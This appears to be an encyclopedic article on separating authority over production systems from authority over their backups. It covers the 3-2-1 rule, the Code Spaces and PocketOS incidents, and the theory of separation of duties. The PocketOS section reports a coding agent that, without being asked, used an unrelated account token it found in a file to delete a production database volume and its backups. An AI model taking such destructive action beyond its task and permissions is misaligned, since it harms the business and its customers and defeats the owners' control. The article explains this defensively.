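# Separation of duties between a production system and its backups

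## Production, backups and the authority over each

Separation of duties between a production system and its backups is the computer security rule that no single credential, person or program should be able to destroy both a live system and the backups and keys needed to restore it. The production system is the live system and data that an organisation runs on, such as a shop's order database or a hospital's patient records. Separation of duties, which organisations first worked out for people, means dividing a sensitive operation, in this case the permanent destruction of data, so that no party can complete it alone.

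The rule matters today in large part because of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment for the key. A victim with good backups has less reason to pay, so attackers often try to encrypt or erase the backups too, according to *IT Backup* (2025), guidance from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency. Backups are also exposed to accidents, because a mistaken command can reach them as easily as a malicious one.

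### Replica, snapshot and backup

People use the word "backup" for almost any second copy of data. McCaffrey, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving the 3-2-1 backup rule for more resilient data* that researchers use it to mean syncing files to the cloud, copying them to an external drive or running redundant disks, among other things. These arrangements protect against different losses.

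A replica is a second copy that the storage system keeps current by writing the same data in at least two places. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026), in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish synchronous replication, which copies data to the other site in real time, from asynchronous replication, which copies it after a delay or at set intervals. If a fire destroys the first site, the organisation can carry on from the second. But replication also copies harmful changes. If someone deletes a table by mistake, it disappears from the replica too, either at once or some minutes later. McCaffrey and colleagues therefore advise copying data in one direction only, to storage where nobody can alter it afterwards, and keeping older versions there.

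A snapshot records the state of data at one moment and saves space by storing only what differs from the source data, called its base. If a 10-terabyte database changes by 200 gigabytes in a day, a snapshot of the previous day needs about 200 gigabytes and relies on the base for everything else. Restoring from a snapshot is fast, so it is a good way to recover a file deleted by mistake. But Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that a snapshot is usually useless if its base is lost.

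Strictly, a backup is a periodic copy of production data on another set of storage devices, some of which may be offline. Restoring it returns the data to its state at the last run, so the organisation loses anything written since. How far back the copies go matters just as much, because corruption can spread for weeks before anyone notices. Ruggiero and Heckathorn (2012), in *Data Backup Options*, warn that rolling backups, which replace the old copy with the newest version of each file, can carry corruption into the backup unnoticed. ANSSI's example schedule keeps daily backups for 15 days, monthly ones for a year and annual ones for five years. Under that schedule, damage that began three weeks ago is in every daily copy, and the newest clean monthly copy may be three to about seven weeks old.

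| Copy | Failed disk | Accidental deletion | Slow corruption | Malicious administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica on other hardware | Survives | Lost, unless the system also keeps older versions | Lost, unless the system also keeps older versions | Lost if the administrator's rights cover it |
| Snapshot on the production storage | Usually lost with its base | Survives deletion of a file, often not of the whole volume | Survives if it predates the damage | Lost if the administrator's rights cover it |
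| Backup on separate storage | Survives | Survives, as of the last run | Survives if it predates the damage | Lost if the administrator's rights cover it |

The way data is copied determines whether it survives a failed disk, an accidental deletion or slow corruption. But a malicious administrator can delete any replica, snapshot or backup that their account has permission to delete, regardless of how it was made.

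### Credentials, authority and the recovery plane

An access system grants rights to identities. An identity may be a person, a service such as a nightly backup job, or an agent, which is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools and credentials. A credential is a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an access key, or an API token, which a program attaches to its requests to another program. Whoever presents a valid token receives the rights of the identity the token belongs to.

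Applications normally read and write individual records or files. Administrators also have a management interface, the console, command line or API through which they create, resize and remove the storage itself. Deleting a database record by record takes many operations, but one request through the management interface can remove the volume, the virtual disk that holds the whole database. The request names the volume and the action and includes a token. The interface checks that the token is valid, finds the identity it belongs to, confirms that this identity may delete that volume, and then deletes the volume. It does not check why the request was made. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that a flaw in the interface can let an intruder destroy data, and that malware on a machine used to manage storage can also compromise future backups.

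An identity's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or by obtaining further rights. This may be much broader than its listed permissions. For example, an account that lacks the right to delete backups but can edit permissions can grant itself that right.

The blast radius of an identity's authority is everything that one mistake or stolen credential can damage before a new authorisation is required. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on software agents that write and change code, traces it through credentials, file permissions, network routes and any service that will act on the identity's behalf. Two systems shown separately on an architecture diagram can still be within the same blast radius.

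The recovery plane consists of the backups, the keys needed to read them, and the controls that create, retain, delete and restore them. Protecting the copies alone is not enough. An encrypted backup cannot be read without its key, and Chandramouli and Hibbard want organisations to protect keys, backup catalogues and directory services (the systems that hold user accounts) along with the data. The controls also need protection. Their draft describes how an intruder who cannot touch the existing copies can interfere with the backup process, wait until the good copies are too old to be useful, and then attack production. The right to change the backup schedule can therefore be as dangerous as the right to delete backups. The right to restore is dangerous too, because it can be used to overwrite live files with old or doctored ones. ANSSI tells organisations to treat every backup operator as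 a highly privileged administrator.

### Why shared authority defeats a backup

The case for separating the recovery plane from production has three steps:

1. As protection, a backup has value only when production data is gone or damaged.
2. If the event that destroys production can also destroy the backup, the backup adds nothing against that event.
3. A credential with rights over both makes every misuse of it such an event.

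Suppose, as an invented example, that in a given year hardware faults have a 2 per cent chance of destroying production and, independently, a 2 per cent chance of destroying the backup at the same time. The chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, about 1 in 2,500. If one credential has rights over both, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody misuses it to delete everything, the chance of total loss rises to about 0.54 per cent, or 1 in 185. A second backup under the same credential cuts the hardware risk to 0.0008 per cent, but neither it nor any further copy reduces the 0.5 per cent risk of misuse.

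A backup under shared control still protects against disk failure, which doesn't depend on anyone misusing a credential. Step 2 also describes what a person who misuses a credential can do, which may be more than they actually do. If they delete production and leave the backup alone, the organisation recovers by luck. An extortionist has strong reason to delete the backups too, while someone who mistypes a name may well delete only one volume. But no organisation can plan on that luck, and both people could do the same damage.

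Four kinds of actor may misuse a credential. A careless operator deletes the wrong volume, perhaps because two have similar names. A hostile insider abuses rights the employer granted. An outsider steals a password or finds a token in a file. A program acts on a wrong inference; for example, a clean-up script treats a volume as abandoned because nothing has read from it for a month. Agents belong in this last group. Jarmak describes one self-reported case from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database using credentials that also gave access to the backups.

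The management interface receives the same valid request from all four and carries it out. Most precautions address one actor at a time. Training makes the operator less careless, a second login factor hinders the thief, and better instructions may keep a program from misusing its access. These precautions make misuse less likely but don't limit what it can reach. Jarmak makes this point about agents, noting that a warning in the prompt changes an agent's instructions but not its capabilities. Removing backup rights from the production credential reduces the damage that anyone holding it can do, including someone the organisation did not anticipate.

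Official guidance sorts recovery by cause. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish non-malicious recovery, which follows a natural disaster, hardware failure or human error, from cyber-attack recovery, which calls for hardened, locked and isolated copies. The division is sensible for disasters and hardware failures but fits human error less well. An operator who makes a mistake with a credential that controls both production and backups can do as much harm as an attacker, and in that case too the organisation needs the isolated copy.

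### The 3-2-1 rule

The best-known advice on backups predates most of these concerns. McCaffrey and colleagues trace the 3-2-1 rule to a 2009 book by Peter Krogh on managing digital photographs. Ruggiero and Heckathorn, writing for the US government's computer emergency team, gave it in a form that many guides still follow:

- Keep three copies of any important file, the primary and two backups.
- Keep them on two types of media, so that one kind of hazard does not ruin them all.
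- Keep one copy offsite, away from the home or business.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, still recommends the rule to businesses.

Each number in Krogh's 3-2-1 rule is meant to protect against a physical hazard, and none specifies who controls the copies. That omission mattered little for his readers, who had no IT department and owned and looked after all their copies themselves. Keeping discs in another building also provided some access control, because nobody could erase them by typing a command. Ruggiero and Heckathorn observe that data on non-rewritable discs cannot be erased by accident.

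Cloud storage removed that side effect. A company can now keep its database on a virtual disk, one backup in object storage (a service that holds files as separate items) in the same region and another on a different continent, and delete all three from one browser window. It has three copies and a distant site, and could argue that it has two media. In *Code Spaces*, an article on a hosting company that closed after an intruder deleted its data and backups, Marks (2014) did not count copies in several regions as offsite if a single console controlled them. He thought a disgruntled employee or ex-employee was more likely to be responsible than a hacker, but gave no figures. He recommended keeping the backup under another account that shares nothing with the primary one except possibly the billing, which would help against either.

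An institution can have the same problem without an attack. McCaffrey and colleagues describe researchers whose files belong to a personal account on the university's storage service. When a researcher leaves and the university deletes the account, the files are deleted too, however many colleagues shared access to them. They add lack of file ownership to the usual list of failure modes and note that an independent photographer never faces this problem.

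Later versions of the rule only partly fix this omission. The 4-3-2 variant adds another copy at each level, which helps against hardware faults but does not address shared credentials. The 3-2-1-1-0 variant adds a copy with no internet connection and checks that the copies contain no errors. ANSSI keeps the original numbers but requires one of the two backups to be offline, on a medium disconnected from every information system. A stolen token cannot be used to delete a tape stored offline, but a person with the key to the room can still destroy it.

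For copies that stay online, ANSSI recommends keeping backup servers out of the production directory, so that an administrator of one is not automatically an administrator of the other, and giving each backup installation its own administrator accounts. Chandramouli and Hibbard ask for the same division in the cloud, where copies meant for recovery from an attack should sit in a separate account, under management systems that ordinary production and backup credentials cannot access. They recommend, but do not require, a completely separate set of these copies for critical and sensitive systems. An organisation that relies on its existing copies instead should verify that at least some of them are independent of production and inaccessible to anyone who has compromised it.

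## What happens when one credential can delete both

At both Code Spaces and PocketOS, a single credential could delete the production data and its backups. In June 2014 an extortionist gained control of Code Spaces' Amazon account and deleted most of what the company had stored there, and the company closed. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS found an access token in a file and used it to delete the production database. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting provider still had a copy.

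### Code Spaces

Code Spaces hosted other companies' source code in two version-control systems, Subversion and Git. It rented its servers and storage from Amazon Web Services. Its website promised that it duplicated customers' code across data centres on three continents. According to Goldman (2014), in *Code Spaces Destroyed by Cyber Attack*, the company also advertised a full recovery plan that it said was practised and proven.

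The main record of the attack is the company's closing notice, which Dissent (2014), in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*, reproduced from a cached copy. The events in it took about 12 hours:

1. On Tuesday 17 June a distributed denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic from many machines at once, hit the company's servers. Code Spaces had dealt with many of these before.
2. In the Amazon control panel, staff found messages from an intruder asking them to write to a Hotmail address.
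3. They wrote to it, and the intruder demanded a large fee to stop the flood.
4. Staff checked how far the intruder had got. He had not logged in to any of the machines, because he did not have the private keys.
5. They changed the passwords to the control panel. The intruder had already created spare logins for himself, and when he saw them trying to take back the account he began deleting things at random.
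6. By the time staff regained control, he had removed every disk snapshot, every storage bucket and every machine image (a template from which a server can be rebuilt), along with some of the live disks and several servers.

The private keys did not protect the data because they controlled only server logins, which administrators used to work with files. The intruder could use the control panel, which was the management interface, to delete a whole disk without opening any of its files.

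The company listed its "offsite backups" among the things he had partly or completely deleted. It did not say where it kept them, but someone using the panel could delete them at any distance. Patrick Thomas, a security consultant whom Goldman quotes, agreed with Marks that such copies do not really count as offsite. He suggested the term "diversified backups" to draw attention to the kinds of threat that the copies must survive.

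Changing the passwords could not have worked on its own. It shut out anyone relying on the old passwords, but the spare logins the intruder had set up in advance were separate identities. His control over the account also let him create more logins with control over it. The owners were trying to evict him through the same panel he was using to delete their data, and they had no copies beyond its reach. Had the backups been in a second Amazon account where he had no login, as Marks recommended after the attack, the company could have rebuilt even if he had destroyed production.

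The intruder destroyed the backups more thoroughly than the live data. Subversion repositories with one web address format were deleted from the live disks and from every backup. Those with another format survived on the live disks, as did all the Git repositories, but the intruder deleted all their backups and snapshots. The intruder also deleted all the disks that held database files, along with their backups. Customers who recovered their code from Code Spaces exported it from the few production machines that the intruder had missed.

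How the intruder got into the panel is unknown. When a reader asked whether Code Spaces had used a second login factor, Dissent replied that it would help to know how the intruder had gained control. A second factor might have kept him out at the start. Marks suspected a disgruntled current or former employee, but the company wrote that it had no reason to think so.

Code Spaces stopped trading at once, although some customers' code had survived. It cited the cost of dealing with the attack, the refunds it expected to owe and the damage to its credibility.

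### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a long post on X the next day, before he got the data back. A copy of the post survives as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning a login it was using did not match what the system expected. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

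The agent needed a credential and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent then sent Railway's API one request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

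Railway's API required no confirmation before deleting a volume. Crane complained that it neither made the caller type "DELETE" nor warned that the volume held production data. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that the API carried out the request because the token was valid, as it did for the automated scripts that many customers use to deploy software. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, had 48 hours to undo it, but the API offered no such period.

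Crane later asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging, and had not checked. This fits the sequence of events, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a language model composes such an explanation when asked for one. The API request is better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce the same request.

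Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Within ten minutes Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X, and Cooper replied that this should not have been possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. He did not say where he had kept it, but the agent's request evidently had not deleted it.

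PocketOS restored that copy and resumed operating with three months of records missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced this two or three days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to the Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated Monday 27 April. Both Crane and Cooper said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. The recovery therefore depended on reaching someone at Railway who could carry out the restore.

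### Whether narrower tokens existed

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist. He listed four kinds of access:

- An account token covers everything in the customer's account, across every workspace the customer belongs to.
- A workspace token covers one workspace, such as a team's.
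- A project token covers one project and can be confined to one environment within it, such as staging.
- OAuth, a system for granting access to outside applications, lets a user approve specific permissions for each application.

The token on Crane's machine was an account token, the broadest of Railway's token types. Crane was wrong to claim that Railway had no scoped tokens at all. It had project tokens, and one confined to staging would presumably have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume.

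Crane's complaint about operations has more merit. The first three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not describe any way to restrict them to particular commands. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. If the domains belonged to production, a project token for production might also have carried the right to delete the production database. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that option for third-party applications, and Crane was using the command line.

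Abdelwahab also conceded that the token-creation process did not make the choice clear, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Crane said he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. By both accounts, a customer could create a credential for a minor task without realising that it could also delete the database.

Other customers put more of the blame on Crane. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one person replied that people should be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. Another said that scoped keys would be nice. Keeping tokens out of files helps, but the owner has to get it right for every token and every file.

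### Which backup Railway restored

Crane believed that every recent backup was gone. He quoted a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that Railway stored the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. In his view these were snapshots, and a real backup belonged somewhere the same failure could not destroy it.

Abdelwahab described the incident differently, writing that the agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps its own offsite disaster backups in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He reported that the customer had all its data back but did not say which copy Railway had used.

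The other accounts do not settle it:

- Cooper, in a statement that Leib quotes, mentioned user backups and disaster backups together, and said only that Railway had restored the data. Leib's article connects the recovery with the offsite disaster backups.
- A reply on Railway's forum, in a thread begun by docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery to a snapshot that Railway keeps for cases in which a customer deletes infrastructure. The thread does not show whether the person who wrote it works for Railway, and "snapshot" could describe either kind of copy.
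- The customer in that thread wrote that Railway had credited the disaster backups, and that PocketOS had configured no backups of its own. Abdelwahab's post contains neither claim, and Crane's account mentions volume backups that disappeared.

What the case shows about separation depends on which copy Railway used. If it was an offsite disaster backup, PocketOS recovered from a copy that its own credentials probably could not reach, since Abdelwahab describes no command that lets customers manage or delete those backups. If it was one of the customer's volume backups, the token had already removed them from view, and the data survived only because, by luck, Railway's system had not yet erased it.

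Either way, the agent's request did not destroy the copy, but Crane could not restore it himself. His claim that the backups were gone was wrong, because Railway still had the data on its systems, but a customer could not see or use it that weekend.

Some later accounts still report a permanent loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. Tom's Hardware's first report, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), calls the destruction irretrievable, although its follow-up describes the data as restored, apparently in full. The AI Incident Database entry does include the recovery. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) misidentifies the credential the agent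 found as an Amazon Web Services key. It was a Railway token, and Amazon's access controls played no part.

### The same command eleven days earlier

On 13 April 2026 another Railway customer deleted a production database with the same command and presented it as their own mistake. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), wrote that the database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. They then removed the wrong one through the API. They asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from before 20:40 UTC that day, even a low-level copy from its own infrastructure.

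A Railway employee answered that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The employee said the 48-hour recovery window applied only to volumes deleted through the dashboard, where Railway queued the deletion and emailed the customer a link to undo it. The employee did not mention disaster backups. Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it for some time.

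Railway told one customer that data deleted this way was gone for good, but less than two weeks later it recovered another customer's data after the same command. Abdelwahab's post does not explain the difference. Railway may have had a usable copy in only one of the cases. Or perhaps nobody looked for one on 13 April, while in the later case Crane's post brought in the chief executive after drawing what Leib says were more than 6.8 million views. Customers can't base a disaster plan on a backup that the provider may or may not offer.

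Railway users had discussed this weakness well before either deletion. In the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a customer named tlonny asked how to keep backups safe when someone wipes a volume. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too. Another user replied that protecting them did not seem possible.

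### What Railway changed

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to volume deletions through the API. In *Changelog #0288*, Railway told customers that these deletions now "soft-delete" the volume, which makes the data unavailable at once but erases it only after the delay. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had also delayed the deletion of backups and would review how customers choose a token's scope.

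With this change, a single mistaken request no longer destroys a volume immediately. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, and the change would have given him two days to undo it himself. But the change does not separate the backups from production. One token can still start the deletion of both, and both are lost if nobody notices in time.

Railway's *Backups* reference page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's guide to protecting databases, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, adds that if customers delete a project or volume, only offsite logical dumps survive. A logical dump is an export of the database to an ordinary file, which the customer can store anywhere and load into another database.

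Customers can lose data on Railway in several ways, and the delay covers only some of them.

| Action | Recovery before the change | Recovery after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume in the dashboard | Undo within 48 hours | Undo within 48 hours |
| Deleting a volume through the API | None, according to Railway's staff on 13 April | Undo within 48 hours |
| Wiping a volume but keeping it in place | Volume backups go with the data | Volume backups still go with the data; a dump stored elsewhere survives |
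| Deleting tables from inside the database | Volume backups, if the customer had enabled them | Volume backups or a dump, if the customer has them |

Later cases on the forum show where the delay does not help. In *Production Data Loss*, the customer muckenhammer-create (2026) reported on 7 May accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply pointed to the 48-hour window for deleted volumes but treated a wiped volume as a separate case. That same month, the customer docrocket-mad lost data when a command run inside the database deleted the tables but left the volume intact. Railway's safeguard for deleted volumes did not apply, and this customer had no backups in the dashboard. Ordinary volume backups would have helped, because a command that only deletes tables does not affect them.

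The guide's example of an offsite copy is a nightly job that exports the database and uploads the file to a storage bucket, which the guide tells the reader to create in the same Railway project. An account token covers everything in the account, presumably including that bucket, so the customer would have a separate copy under the same authority, much as Code Spaces had. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which would protect much better against a misused token.

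Abdelwahab also recommended that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, an interface built for AI tools. It issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects a tool may reach, and offers a fixed set of operations. He wrote that this made it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Crane had warned customers against the same server, arguing that it relied on the authorisation model that had just failed him. Short-lived tokens limited to chosen projects answer part of his objection. But the agent at PocketOS found an old token on disk and called the API directly, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it found a similar token.

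### How far the cases generalise

These cases do not show how often one credential destroys both production and its backups. Code Spaces and PocketOS are well known because the losses were dramatic, and people write to a support forum when something has gone wrong. Customers who undid a deletion from the dashboard had little reason to post about it.

The forum threads show that the danger at Railway existed even without an agent. The customer who lost a database on 13 April used the same command as the agent at PocketOS, and tlonny had foreseen that a slip during routine testing could cause the same kind of loss. ANSSI warns that ransomware operators often try to encrypt or erase backups, which suggests that the deliberate attack on Code Spaces in 2014 was not an isolated case. However, the Code Spaces intruder began deleting only when the owners tried to remove him.

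## Separation of duties among people: origins and exact statement

Accountants had a rule against this kind of concentrated control long before computers existed: the person who holds the cash does not keep the ledger. A cashier who does both can take £100 from the till and leave a £100 sale out of the ledger, and the books will still match the cash. If a colleague keeps the ledger from copies of the receipts, the next count will come up £100 short unless the colleague helps hide the theft. Accountants extend the idea to four functions: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and checking the record against the asset. Ideally, nobody performs more than one of them.

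When one employee handles the cash and another keeps the ledger, the cashier can still steal, but the next count exposes the theft in time for the firm to try to recover its loss. Banks use a stricter form for payments, known as maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before the money leaves the bank. Backups need the stricter form because detecting the deletion of the last copy does not restore it.

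### Two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, introduced the idea to the computer security literature as one of eight design principles. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri write in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that they know of no earlier mention in the field. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle "separation of privilege" and credited it to the computer scientist Roger Needham, who observed in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock needing one.

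They reasoned that once the lock is shut, the owner can store the keys in different places and make different people, organisations or programs responsible for them. From then on, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

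All three dangers apply to backups, but a second key adds little if one person carries both on the same ring.

### How least privilege differs

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege as a separate principle: every program and every user should work with only the rights the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. The two principles often call for the same change, but an identity can satisfy one and break the other. Two invented examples show how:

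- A small company has one infrastructure administrator, whose job includes removing old production volumes and expired backups. Her account can do both and nothing else. It satisfies least privilege, because she needs every right she has, but she could destroy the database and all its backups in an afternoon.
- A support engineer needs only to read production logs, but his account can also delete production volumes. It has no rights over the backups. The account breaks least privilege and satisfies separation of duties, because he cannot destroy both production and backups by himself.

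The token at PocketOS, which Crane had created only to manage web domains, broke both principles.

A review based on least privilege starts from a person's job and removes any rights it does not need. In the first example, the reviewer would find nothing to remove. To separate the duties, the company has to change the job, perhaps by having someone else delete expired backups.

### What Clark and Wilson added

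In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on security for commercial data. They argued that earlier research had concentrated on confidentiality, which the defence establishment wanted, at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed. Integrity means that data is correct and that people change it only in proper ways. As NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records, Clark and Wilson proposed a policy with three parts: separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

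A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved program that leaves the records consistent with one another. For example, a program that records a payment to a supplier lowers the bank balance and the debt to that supplier by the same amount. But consistent records can still be false, and a computer normally has no sensors to check them against the world. Li and colleagues explain that Clark and Wilson therefore relied on different people to perform different parts of the operation.

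Their example was a purchase. Someone orders the goods, someone checks the invoice against the order, someone checks that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and someone authorises the payment. If one clerk does all four for an order of 50 chairs, every record can show 50 chairs when none came. A warehouse worker counting the chairs would notice that they were missing. *Commercial Security* gives a similar example from stock-keeping, in which no one may both enter new stock and check stock out, because they might be tempted to adjust both entries.

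This argument applies to deletion as well, because only someone who knows the business can judge whether the company still needs a volume.

### Static and dynamic separation

Many organisations grant permissions through role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "backup operator", and each user receives the permissions of the roles they belong to. The organisation can then use static separation, which separates duties in advance by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that no user may belong to both.

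Dynamic separation lets a user hold both roles but prevents them from performing two steps of the same transaction. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) illustrates this with the process of issuing a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not do both for the same voucher.

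Sandhu's method stores each voucher's history in its own record:

1. The record starts with three open steps: prepare (clerk), approve (supervisor), issue (clerk).
2. When Tom prepares the voucher, the system writes his name in place of "clerk" in the first step.
3. Dick approves it, and the system records his name in the second.
4. If Tom now tries to issue the cheque, the system finds his name in the record and refuses. Harry can issue it.

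This flexibility lets a supervisor stand in for a clerk during a lunch break and prepare a voucher, provided that someone else approves it. Sandhu reported that Clark and Wilson considered dynamic separation very difficult and thought it should be optional at most. He disagreed, as did Nash and Poland, who described a dynamic policy from real commerce that a system could apply efficiently. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly even though it did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

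The term "dynamic separation of duty" has a second, potentially misleading meaning. In the American standard for role-based access control, it means a rule that stops a user from activating two exclusive roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues argue that this rule does not separate duties. An administrator could log in as production operator at 9:00 and delete the database, then log out and return as backup operator at 9:05 to delete the backups. Li and colleagues see the rule as a form of least privilege, since it limits what the user can do during any one session.

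Static separation can fail when a user's permissions change over time. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can now approve payment for his own order. Li and colleagues suggest either cancelling any open transactions that involve a permission before taking it away from a user, or keeping a history of those transactions.

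Static separation is usually the better way to stop one person from destroying both production and backups. The two deletions are separate requests, often to different systems, and no voucher connects them. The organisation would need a shared history of who had deleted what in production and in the backups to apply a dynamic rule, and whoever controlled that history could defeat the rule. Dynamic separation is better suited to a single dangerous request, such as when one administrator asks to delete a backup and another must approve it.

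### The formal version

Li and colleagues give the static rule an exact form. It begins with a list of the *n* permissions needed for a sensitive task, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and a threshold *k*, the smallest number of users who should be able to complete the task together. The threshold must be greater than 1 and no greater than *n*. If *P*(*u*) is the set of all permissions that user *u* holds through any role, the system is safe when, for every choice of *k* − 1 users,

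*P*(*u*₁) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*u*ₖ₋₁) ⊉ {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}.

In words, no group of fewer than *k* users together holds all *n* permissions.

For production and backups, the list contains "delete production" and "delete backups", and *k* is 2. The only groups smaller than two are single users, so no user may hold both permissions. Suppose Ana can delete production and Ben can delete backups. The system is safe, although together they could still destroy everything. If Ana joins an on-call role that can also delete backups, the system becomes unsafe, even if she never uses her new permission.

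With a higher threshold, more people would have to conspire. In the purchasing example, Li and colleagues require at least three users for the four steps. They describe a company where Alice can record the arrival of goods and authorise payment, while Bob can place orders and check invoices. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they hold all four permissions, so the company fails the three-user requirement.

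The list must also match the harm the policy is meant to prevent. If an organisation encrypts its backups, someone can ruin them either by deleting the copies or by destroying the keys. The organisation therefore needs two lists, one with "delete production" and "delete backups" and the other with "delete production" and "destroy backup keys". The definition allows this because an organisation can apply several policies at once. A single list of all three permissions with *k* = 2 would only stop one user from holding all three. A user who could delete production and destroy the keys would still pass, and he could leave the organisation with no readable data.

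### How hard the rule is to check

Checking the rule is coNP-complete in general. If a system is unsafe, anyone can confirm this quickly once they know which users to check, but no known method is fast in every case at finding those users or proving that no such group exists. Li and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete by using the set covering problem, a standard hard problem that asks whether a fixed number of sets, chosen from a larger collection, can together cover every item on a list. They turn each item into a permission and each set into a user, so finding a few users who together hold all the permissions is the same problem as finding a few sets that cover all the items.

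The difficulty comes from large thresholds. In a company with 1,000 users, a simple search for *k* = 3 examines 499,500 pairs, and for *k* = 6 it examines about 8 trillion groups of five. For *k* = 2 it compares each of the 1,000 users' permissions with the list. A computer can do that after every change to the permissions, so the general result is no obstacle to separating production from backups.

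Checking whether a set of role exclusions enforces a policy is harder. Li and colleagues show that deciding whether exclusions between pairs of roles will always enforce it, whichever roles users later receive, is coNP-complete, even for *k* = 2 if the list of permissions can be long. With only two permissions, the check is easy. No role may grant both, and no user may be able to combine a role that grants one with a role that grants the other. But the answer can change when someone edits a role. If a company makes "production administrator" and "backup administrator" exclusive and later adds backup deletion to the on-call role, a production administrator who is on call can delete both production and its backups without breaking the exclusion. Checking each user's actual permissions would reveal this.

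Even that check is limited, because Li and colleagues assume that no one can use one permission to gain another, and a person who can edit permissions may be able to gain many others.

### Why the rule works on people

The formal definition applies to users in an access system, so an administrator with two accounts counts as two users. Splitting duties between those accounts provides only some of the rule's benefits.

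A dishonest employee who needs an accomplice has to find one, reveal the plan and probably share the proceeds. The person approached may refuse or report the plan. Under Sandhu's voucher procedure, two clerks and a supervisor must collude to produce a fraudulent cheque.

A second person can also catch an honest mistake. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. A colleague who did not share that assumption might have checked which database the volume held. This works only if the second person examines the request rather than approving it on trust.

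Finally, each person has to answer for their own part. Sandhu notes that paper systems relied on employees to refuse improper vouchers and on auditors to find violations afterwards. The signatures on a voucher showed who had prepared and approved it. An employee who expects to explain a signature later has a reason to read the voucher before signing.

All of these benefits require two people. Separate credentials provide a different benefit, because a thief who steals one credential, or a faulty script that runs with it, can damage only what that credential controls. An administrator who works alone can have this protection too:

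| Event | Two people with one credential each | One person with two credentials, stored apart |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals one credential | One side survives | One side survives |
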